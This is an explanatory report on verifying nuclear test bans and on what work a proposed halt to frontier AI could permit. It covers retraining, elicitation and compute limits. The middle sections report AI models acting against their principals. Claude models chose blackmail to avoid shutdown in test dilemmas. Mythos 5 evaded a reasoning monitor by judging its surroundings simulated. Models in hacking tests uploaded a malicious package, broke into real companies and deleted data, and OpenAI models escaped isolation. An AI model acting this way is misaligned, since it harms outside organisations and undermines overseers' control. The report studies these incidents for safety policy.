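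The United States has its own political reasons to hesitate. With the detectors in place, it would have to keep to strict zero yield, which the Trump administration has said it will not do if its rivals do not. In February 2026 Rusten recommended talks on standard neutron monitors anyway, and noted that American laboratories had already studied methods for possible use in the Nevada tunnels.

### Asking for an explanation

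Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects a violation should normally try to clear up the matter before asking for an inspection, although it keeps the right to ask for one. Chalmers and Wingo describe the process. The government can question the other country directly, and that country must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask the treaty organisation's director-general for relevant information, or ask the executive council to obtain an explanation, which must arrive within 96 hours. If the explanation is inadequate, the government can ask for more and then call a special council meeting.

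A fast answer may not be useful. China could have denied the alleged test of June 2020 within 48 hours, and the treaty would not have required it to release seismic data. The United States took more than five years to make the accusation publicly and might still have refused to share its intelligence. The organisation's staff could not have settled the matter either, because under the treaty governments judge compliance.

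Chalmers and Wingo also worry that governments will use formal questions to embarrass each other. They studied disputes under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, including the one over the poisoning of Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and concluded that building confidence in private is easier than resolving an accusation in public. They recommend voluntary visits to test sites, which don't have to wait for the treaty.

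### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been talking for months about visiting each other's nuclear facilities. *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, relays CNN's report that China first raised the idea and that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Guancha, reports that they had also discussed test sites.

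The talks were informal and at an early stage, and took place mostly alongside meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. Reuters could not confirm the report. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, describe the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, though China could still have suggested them first. The Americans planned to raise the subject again in the following months, but neither government appears to have announced a visit since.

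China's interest in the visits is somewhat surprising. In May, an American official told reporters that China had privately said it had "no interest" in nuclear arms control talks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Guancha presents the visits as a way to build trust, separate from the three-way arms control negotiations that Trump wants and China rejects. China may find visits easier to accept because they don't limit its arsenal.

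In March China had taken diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the disused "816" nuclear plant in Chongqing. A tour like that would do nothing to answer the American accusations, and a visit to a working laboratory would do little more. The accusations are about Lop Nur, where some analysts think China has dug new shafts for nuclear explosions. Visitors there could at least see whether the shafts lead to a chamber with a steel vessel and X-ray machines, as in Nevada, or to a large empty cavity.

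## What upkeep and testing would a halt to frontier AI have to permit?

No agreement to halt frontier AI development exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of one in November 2025. MIRI is an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone may use for training and bans some kinds of research. People could keep using the AI they already have.

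That last provision creates a maintenance problem, because companies keep working on models after release and some of that work makes the models more capable, much as a new fuze made an old warhead a threat to missile silos. A halt that banned all such work would leave known faults unfixed, but allowing all of it might do little to stop models from becoming more capable.

### What the proposals are meant to stop

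The MIRI draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so the draft also bans work that moves substantially towards it. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a record of several years of researchers solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

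MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route to its agreement. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

AI companies and their staff have asked for less. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause AI development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times (2026). A month later 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the tools for controlling the pace do not exist yet and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

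*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and called for a global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

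During a slowdown, a company can still fix a model's faults by releasing a better successor. During a halt, it can only repair the old model, withdraw it, or leave it as it is.

### Why a finished model still needs work

An AI model needs upkeep mainly because people learn more about it and the world around it changes. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not age as plutonium does, so a stored copy would work as well in 2060 as it does today.

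As people use an AI model, some of them learn how to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned from them to strengthen its safeguards. If a halt prevented a company from doing this, its safeguards would stay the same while attackers could share every weakness they found.

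Companies also discover faults in their models after release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In a later simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. If a halt that banned retraining had begun just after the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to either keep that model in use or withdraw it from customers.

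Withdrawing a model is reasonable if it runs only on its maker's computers, but it doesn't work once the maker has published the weights, because anyone may have a copy. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using such models and focus on preventing large modifications to them.

### Filters, faults and new knowledge

The easiest upkeep to permit would be changes made outside the model, such as adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a monitor that stops an agent partway through a harmful action. Neither changes the weights, and both reduce what a user can get the model to do. Anthropic found that filters it had built for a later model would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

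But filters and monitors can fail. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had reasoned persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. So companies will sometimes need to change the model itself.

Fixing ordinary faults is harder to separate from progress. Suppose a hypothetical AI agent has to complete a task of 50 steps, where one mistake ruins the task, and gets each step right 98 percent of the time. It would finish 36 percent of its attempts (0.98⁵⁰). If engineers halved the error rate, to 1 percent per step, it would finish 61 percent. The engineers could honestly call this a repair, but users would have a much more capable agent.

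New knowledge poses a milder version of the same problem. A model trained on text up to a certain date lacks information about later laws, medicines and software. Its developer can let it search the web, which does not change the weights, or train it on newer text. Either would help programmers who use new versions of software, but would also help attackers, because newer text includes descriptions of newly discovered security flaws. Training also risks making the model better at mathematics or programming, because recent text may contain better worked examples in those subjects.

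### How much can post-training add?

All the retraining described so far is post-training, whatever its purpose. The MIRI draft treats it as post-training and sets one computing limit for any further training of an existing model.

Negotiators choosing such a limit would want to know how much capability each unit of computing adds. Scher and colleagues give no measurement of this for post-training, and they describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses, but their figures allow a rough comparison. They put the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3's base model to reason step by step, which made it much better at hard mathematics and programming.

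The difference is about 10²⁴ operations, or a third of what V3 took. Both figures are rounded estimates, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger. The draft would allow only a tenth as much post-training, which would probably have prevented anyone from repeating R1 with the same methods.

However, better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a model's initial training, it falls to a third of its previous level every year. If post-training improved equally fast, the computing needed would fall to a ninth in two years, and a company could almost achieve R1's gains within the limit. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better training methods. A computing limit on upkeep therefore depends on how well governments can enforce the research ban.

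### Safety retraining

The best-documented recent example of safety retraining began with a test that gave Claude models fictional dilemmas. In some, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

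Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, experimented on older Claude models to learn which kinds of training reduce misbehaviour. Training a model on cases resembling a test for misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

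Training models on the reasons for good behaviour also helped. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondary account, reports that training on good responses alone reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, while adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses reduced it to 3 percent. It also reports that 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

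Such a small data set needs very little computing. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Anthropic does not publish the model's size, but if it has 100 billion parameters, training it once on 3 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than one five-thousandth of the amount at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring. One inspector could read the whole data set in about 150 hours, so a government could check that it contained ethical advice.

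Training this small can still be harmful, because the content of the data matters more than its quantity. Somebody could write 3 million tokens of advice on breaking into computers, and training on them would take just as little computing.

It is less clear whether safety retraining also raises capability. A more trustworthy model may be no better at any particular task, but it is more useful because its owner can give it passwords and let it work alone. Some safety retraining also happens alongside capability training. By adding safety exercises to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score, Anthropic made its models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. Companies also use reinforcement learning to teach models programming. An inspector would find it hard to tell how much of a run that combined safety and capability training was upkeep, because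 the model generates most of its training material during the run, so there is no finished data set to read.

### Finding a model's ceiling

Companies and governments test models to find out what harm people could do with them. A poor score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not try hard enough. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means writing better prompts, adding tools, allowing more attempts, and sometimes training the model further.

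Extra attempts alone can change the result completely. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model breaks into a computer in 5 percent of attempts, the same model has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. An attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and needs only one success, so 92 percent may be a more relevant figure than 5 percent.

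Testers would have to repeat this work during a halt, even on unchanged models, because a model that seemed safe when the halt began might not seem so three years later. Scher and colleagues warn that somebody could discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on an important test. The coalition's technical body would watch for such discoveries.

Successful elicitation can produce a stronger system. A subcritical experiment destroys its plutonium and leaves only data, but testers who train a model to reveal its best performance end up with a working copy that is better than the original. They can delete the copy, but they still know how to make another. If they achieved the same result with a prompt, anyone who saw the prompt could use it.

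The MIRI draft does not fully separate permitted testing from restricted research. It would let officials exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, which makes sense only if an evaluation can involve training. But its commentary says the research ban should cover better algorithms for running models as well as for training them. A tester who found a much better way to make a model work through a problem might therefore have done restricted research during a permitted evaluation.

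### Tests that harm outsiders

Testing can also do direct damage, as four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 show. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise in which Claude had to find text hidden on a fictional company's computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system, so it did.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving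 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in test records that its first search had missed.

The models ran without the protections that Anthropic adds to its released products. This is normal in such tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would also hide how well the model can hack. The most informative tests are therefore also among the most dangerous, and good isolation is essential. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

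Isolation has failed elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported its own models breaking out of an isolated test environment nine days earlier. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

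None of this is a good reason to stop testing during a halt. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, partly because none of them included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one. But a halt that exempted every test from its rules would also exempt careless tests.

### Safety research by AI agents

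The strongest argument for allowing safety research during a halt is that the halt is meant to give that research time. The safety research that AI agents do themselves may be the hardest to supervise.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it and checked the score. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

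Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same problems, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap in safety scores, while the humans closed 20 percent. Eight hours is a short time for research, so the result may reflect the agents' persistence as much as the quality of their ideas. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results.

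The same agents could probably do some capability research. They change how a model learns, measure a score and keep what works, and the score does not have to measure safety. The experiment already included capability tests to check that the safety fixes did not make the models worse. Someone could turn the experiment into capability research by telling the agents to raise those scores instead of preserving them.

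They might not do equally well, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and because improving a frontier model takes far more computing than repairing a small one. The first limitation isn't very reassuring, though, since programming and mathematics are at least as easy to score as deception.

AI companies expect their agents to do this kind of work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, according to The Irish Times. Lermen (2026) quotes a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company would have an automated research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. OpenAI said in September that it had reached the first milestone.

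This weakens an assumption in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues focused on preventing new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence just by running. They warned that if models became able to automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive. A halt that began now would have to deal with the problem of controlling use from the start.

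It is also unclear how much the permitted research would achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a badly misleading estimate of whether the next model is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues' results do not answer this objection, because reducing a fault that people can measure is easier than judging whether a new system has faults that nobody has thought of. If governments relied on such an estimate when deciding to end a halt and resume development, the mistake could do serious harm.

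### Sorting the permitted work

The MIRI draft would let inspectors read the code and data for larger training runs before they begin. That access would be enough to check a small set of written examples, but it would reveal much less about work whose purpose depends on how the developers use the result or what instructions they later give an agent. The table sorts the candidates for permitted work by how much inspectors could learn this way. The middle group contains work that inspectors could recognise but that might still make a model more capable.

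| Activity | Effect on capability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding filters and monitors | Unchanged | The weights stay the same, and users can do less |
| Improving the isolation of test systems | Unchanged | The work protects outsiders and does not touch the model |
| Repeating a standard test with the same prompts and tools | Unchanged | The test measures the model without improving it |
| Fixing ordinary faults | May raise it | Fewer errors let an agent finish longer tasks |
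| Updating knowledge | May raise it | New text can teach skills as well as facts |
| Safety retraining on a small written data set | May raise it, probably only slightly | Inspectors can read the data, but a more reliable model is more useful |
| Elicitation with new prompts or tools | May raise it | Others can copy a method that works |
| Safety exercises mixed into reinforcement learning | Inspection cannot separate upkeep from capability work | One run can teach both good behaviour and new skills |
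| Elicitation through further training | Inspection cannot separate testing from capability work | The test itself can produce a stronger model |
| Safety research by AI agents | Inspection cannot separate safety from capability work | The same agents and methods can pursue either goal |

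## How could an exemption for AI capability testing be drafted?

A halt to frontier AI would have to permit some work that inspectors cannot tell apart from capability research, so the wording of the exemption would matter a lot. Drafters could cap a measurable quantity such as training compute, allow work only for certain purposes, list the permitted acts, limit how capable the resulting model may be, or confine the work to declared sites with observers. Nuclear negotiators tried or discussed a version of each approach.

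Three invented cases show how differently these methods would work. In the first, the repair, a company finds that its model, trained with 10²⁶ operations, sometimes hides its mistakes. A short run of reinforcement learning, using 5 × 10²² operations, fixes the fault but also makes the model better at programming. In the second, the ceiling test, government testers use 2 × 10²³ operations to fine-tune (further train) the same model on hacking exercises, to find out how good at hacking it could become. In the third, the dangerous test model, researchers use 10²⁰ operations to train a small public model to deceive its users, to learn whether their monitoring tools would detect the deception.

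### Limiting the amount of training

> A party may train an existing model further, provided that all such training since this agreement took effect totals no more than 10²³ operations.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests as a precedent for the limits in MIRI's draft agreement. The draft bans new training runs using more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models using more than 10²³ operations. Any run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

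The repair could go ahead if the inspectors approved it. The ceiling test would be illegal unless the coalition's technical body used its power to exempt safety evaluations. The researchers would not have to tell anyone about the dangerous test model. Its small size restricts the harm it could do, but a compute limit does not depend on what a model has learned.

There is no agreement on where to set the computing limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose outright bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Only MIRI's proposal gives a limit for post-training, and that limit may be less strict than it looks. MIRI's rounded totals put the post-training of DeepSeek-R1 at about ten times the limit. But *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that for R1-Zero, a closely related model, reinforcement learning used only 3.75 percent as much computing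 as the initial training. If the initial training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the reinforcement learning took about 1.1 × 10²³, barely over the limit. A company with slightly better methods might therefore have achieved much of DeepSeek's improvement within the limit.

European law already sets a limit for modifications, though for a different purpose. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain who has to meet the obligations that the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, places on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is

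10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations

which would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3 eleven times. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose a systemic risk. In this example, that would cut the threshold by nine-tenths.

| Limit or training run | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
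| EU threshold for becoming a provider | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning in the same proportion as R1-Zero's | 3.75 × 10²⁴ | 3.75% |
| EU threshold if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% |
| MIRI's limit for a new model | 10²⁴ | 1% |
| The ceiling test | 2 × 10²³ | 0.2% |
| MIRI's limit for post-training | 10²³ | 0.1% |
| The repair | 5 × 10²² | 0.05% |
| MIRI's threshold for approval | 10²² | 0.01% |

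The EU threshold would be a very weak limit in a halt. A company that crosses it takes on legal duties but can keep training. The threshold also applies only to companies that modify other people's models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines. A halt that copied this rule would leave the companies with the strongest models free to retrain them. Because the threshold is a share of the original compute, the largest models would also get the largest allowance.

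A drafter would also have to decide whether to add successive runs together. MIRI's draft sets its limit for each run and does not specify whether several runs on one model count as one. The most anyone could keep outside a monitored site is sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, which could do 10²² operations in about a week. An owner who stopped each run just short of 10²² operations could do about 50 unreported runs a year, or 5 × 10²³ operations in total, five times the post-training limit. The clause above closes this gap by counting all the training together, although someone would still have to detect the small runs.

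Governments would also need to count in the same way. One method in the Commission's guidelines is

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For the sixteen H100s, this is 16 × 630,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5, or about 10²². A company that reported 25 percent utilisation instead of 50 would halve its total without changing the run. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, also counts 32 chips that only scored answers during reinforcement learning. A rival that left such chips out would report less computing for the same work.

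### Asking what the work is for

> A party may train or modify a model for the sole purpose of measuring or reducing the harm that AI could do.

China wanted a similar exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, but the test ban treaty does not include one.

The ceiling test and the dangerous test model would both pass easily. Whether the repair passed would depend on whether the company had wanted the improvement in programming, and only the company knows that.

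The EU AI Act has an exemption of this kind. It excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* says the exclusion is meant to respect the freedom of science. The Act also excludes product research and testing until the product reaches the market or enters service. A company could therefore carry out the repair without the Act applying, but would have to comply once it released the result.

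That makes sense in a law about products, because an unreleased product cannot harm customers. A halt aims to prevent development itself, so copying the second exclusion would exempt most of what the halt is meant to stop.

The first exclusion is narrower than its wording suggests, and companies and researchers disagree with regulators about the less obvious cases. Apollo Research argues that it does not cover everything a company does with AI internally. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* argues that the Act can apply to academics' research too.

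According to the 2025 paper, adding a user interface to a model turns it into an AI system under the EU AI Act, but the difference between a model and a system is legally uncertain. The Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions also still apply. That would matter for hacking tests like Anthropic's, which reached real companies by mistake.

MIRI's draft presumes that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the draft's limits without the technical body's authorisation, so no one has to prove the developer's motive. An agreement could also require researchers to register their purpose and plans before they start. That would make it harder to invent a safety purpose afterwards, but companies would soon learn how to describe their work so that it seemed to qualify for the exemption.

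### Listing what is allowed

> A party may change an existing model only by adding filters and monitors, or by training it on written safety examples that inspectors have read.

The nuclear powers never managed to agree on a list like this for their experiments. The AI version would ban all three cases, because the repair uses reinforcement learning, the ceiling test trains the model to hack, and the dangerous test model learns from examples of deception.

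Under MIRI's draft, training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list. Adding reinforcement learning to the list would allow the repair, but it would also allow a company to train a model solely for programming, because the same technique can teach a model honesty or hacking.

A list also goes out of date. Researchers who invented a better safety method could not use it in a larger run until the technical body approved it, and either the United States or China could veto that. A deadline for decisions would help with slow officials, but it would not stop a government that wanted to block a rival's work.

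### Judging the resulting model

> A party may modify a model by any method, provided that no new version scores higher on the agreed tests than the model it declared when this agreement took effect.

This is closest to the zero-yield standard, which bans a result (a growing chain reaction) rather than a method. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is similar because it would require a new licence for modifications that increase a model's capability.

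The repair would be illegal if it measurably improved programming. The ceiling test would almost certainly be illegal, since the testers are trying to get a higher score. The dangerous test model would be legal, because a model can be deceptive without being more capable.

Measuring an improvement is harder than it sounds. Suppose the declared model solves 60 percent of 400 programming tasks. If the new version takes a fresh set of 400, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 7 percentage points:

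1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.068

With 10,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Inspectors would have to compare every new version with the original model. If they compared it only with the previous version, a company could add a few points each time and never fail.

The rule would also give companies a reason to test their models thoroughly before the halt began, because a higher declared score would leave more room for later changes. Once the halt began, they would want low scores, so someone other than the companies would have to run the tests.

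Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability directly. They chose to limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. Under a capability limit, a company might discover that it had broken the agreement only after training the illegal model.

### Working only at declared sites

> A party may exceed the other limits for a test at a declared site, provided that inspectors are present and that no model trained there leaves the site.

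American and Soviet scientists accepted observers at their test sites in 1988, and Jill Hruby offered something similar for subcritical experiments in 2023. Civilian nuclear power may be a better model for AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing auditors in AI companies in the same way.

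This method works for the ceiling test and the dangerous test model, because the researchers need only the results. It does not work for the repair, because customers would never get the repaired model. It also cannot stop a tester from remembering a training method that worked.

| Method | Nuclear counterpart | Repair | Ceiling test | Dangerous test model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 150-kiloton cap | Allowed | Banned without special permission | Allowed, and unreported |
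| Purpose | Peaceful explosions | Depends on motive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Closed list | List of permitted experiments | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Outcome | Zero yield | Banned if the gain is measurable | Banned | Allowed |
| Declared site | Observers at test sites | Allowed, but customers cannot use it | Allowed | Allowed |

Combining these approaches would probably work better than using any one alone. Companies could release a repaired model if they had used approved methods, stayed within a total compute limit and kept any gain in capability below a small margin. Tests that needed to exceed these limits would take place at declared sites. Negotiators would still have to choose the margin, and companies would have a strong incentive to use all of it.

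### Could anyone check?

The newest research is on instruments that show what AI chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that one chip drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different, which is a technical version of a closed list. The method caught nearly all the hidden training in the experiment. Its serious weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the first recordings, the system can classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

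*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), also from November, models a pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation could last just under 19 months. An exemption with fixed numerical limits would therefore need regular review.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a facility-wide power meter could usually distinguish training from ordinary use. Its companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing could be hidden, although rerunning the declared work helps. None of these instruments can distinguish training that repairs a model from training that upgrades it.

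*The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that some small or narrow training runs should be legal. It warns that if governments do not trust the monitoring, they may end up switching off their chips and letting rivals verify the shutdown, which would also stop people from using existing models.

Finding undeclared sites is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with the power of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but are much worse at finding smaller ones. Under the assumptions of the sixteen-chip example, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could do 10²³ operations, MIRI's whole post-training limit, in about 28 hours.

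Research needs even less computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models. He lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, and many rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and resident auditors. Automated checks of a company's code could also help if inspectors could be sure the company had submitted all of it.

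Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear inspections was an early attempt to draw lessons for AI. Baker was fairly optimistic that governments could learn to check AI hardware about as well as they had checked nuclear weapons, if they prepared in time. Later work has made checking hardware look more practical, but has made less progress on how to judge what permitted training is for.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

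Physicists in every country agree on what separates a chain reaction that grows from one that dies out, but no similar threshold marks when an AI model becomes dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while there is no equivalent way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance.

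Computing can be measured, but what a given amount of it can achieve changes over time, whereas a kilogram of TNT always releases the same energy. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing does not pause progress, because data and methods keep improving.

Models, unlike plutonium, are also easy to copy. Testers who delete a model cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A declared site would therefore need strict controls on its network and on everything people carried out.

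Private companies do much of the work in AI, whereas governments own the main nuclear weapon laboratories. Companies compete for customers and staff, so they have a commercial reason to stretch an exemption and to hide their methods from inspectors. But a government could be stricter with a company it does not own than with its own laboratory. It would have less reason to be strict if its armed forces relied on that company's models.

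### How narrow should the exemption be?

One reason to keep the exemption narrow is that nobody knows how much more progress would be dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues argue for conservative limits. A broad safety exemption would also attract companies that wanted to keep improving their products, and many of them could truthfully call their work safety research.

People who want a broader exemption could answer that safety research is one of the main reasons for a halt. Researchers cannot learn how faults arise, or whether a repair works, without training models. A closed list can include only methods that already exist, and a vague one might deter university researchers who cannot afford lawyers.

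Supporters of narrow rules can reasonably reply that small experiments would still be possible, because MIRI's draft would let anyone do training runs below 10²² operations without approval. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. The training data on ethical dilemmas that Anthropic used to improve its models' behavior contained only 3 million tokens.

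The other side's best answer is that a method may work on a small model but fail on a frontier one, and some faults may appear only in the most capable systems. Researchers would then need larger runs and new methods, both of which MIRI's draft restricts. Declared sites would meet much of this need if they had enough chips and inspectors made decisions quickly. But they would not help a company that had to repair a model millions of people were already using, so the case for a broader exemption is strongest for such repairs.
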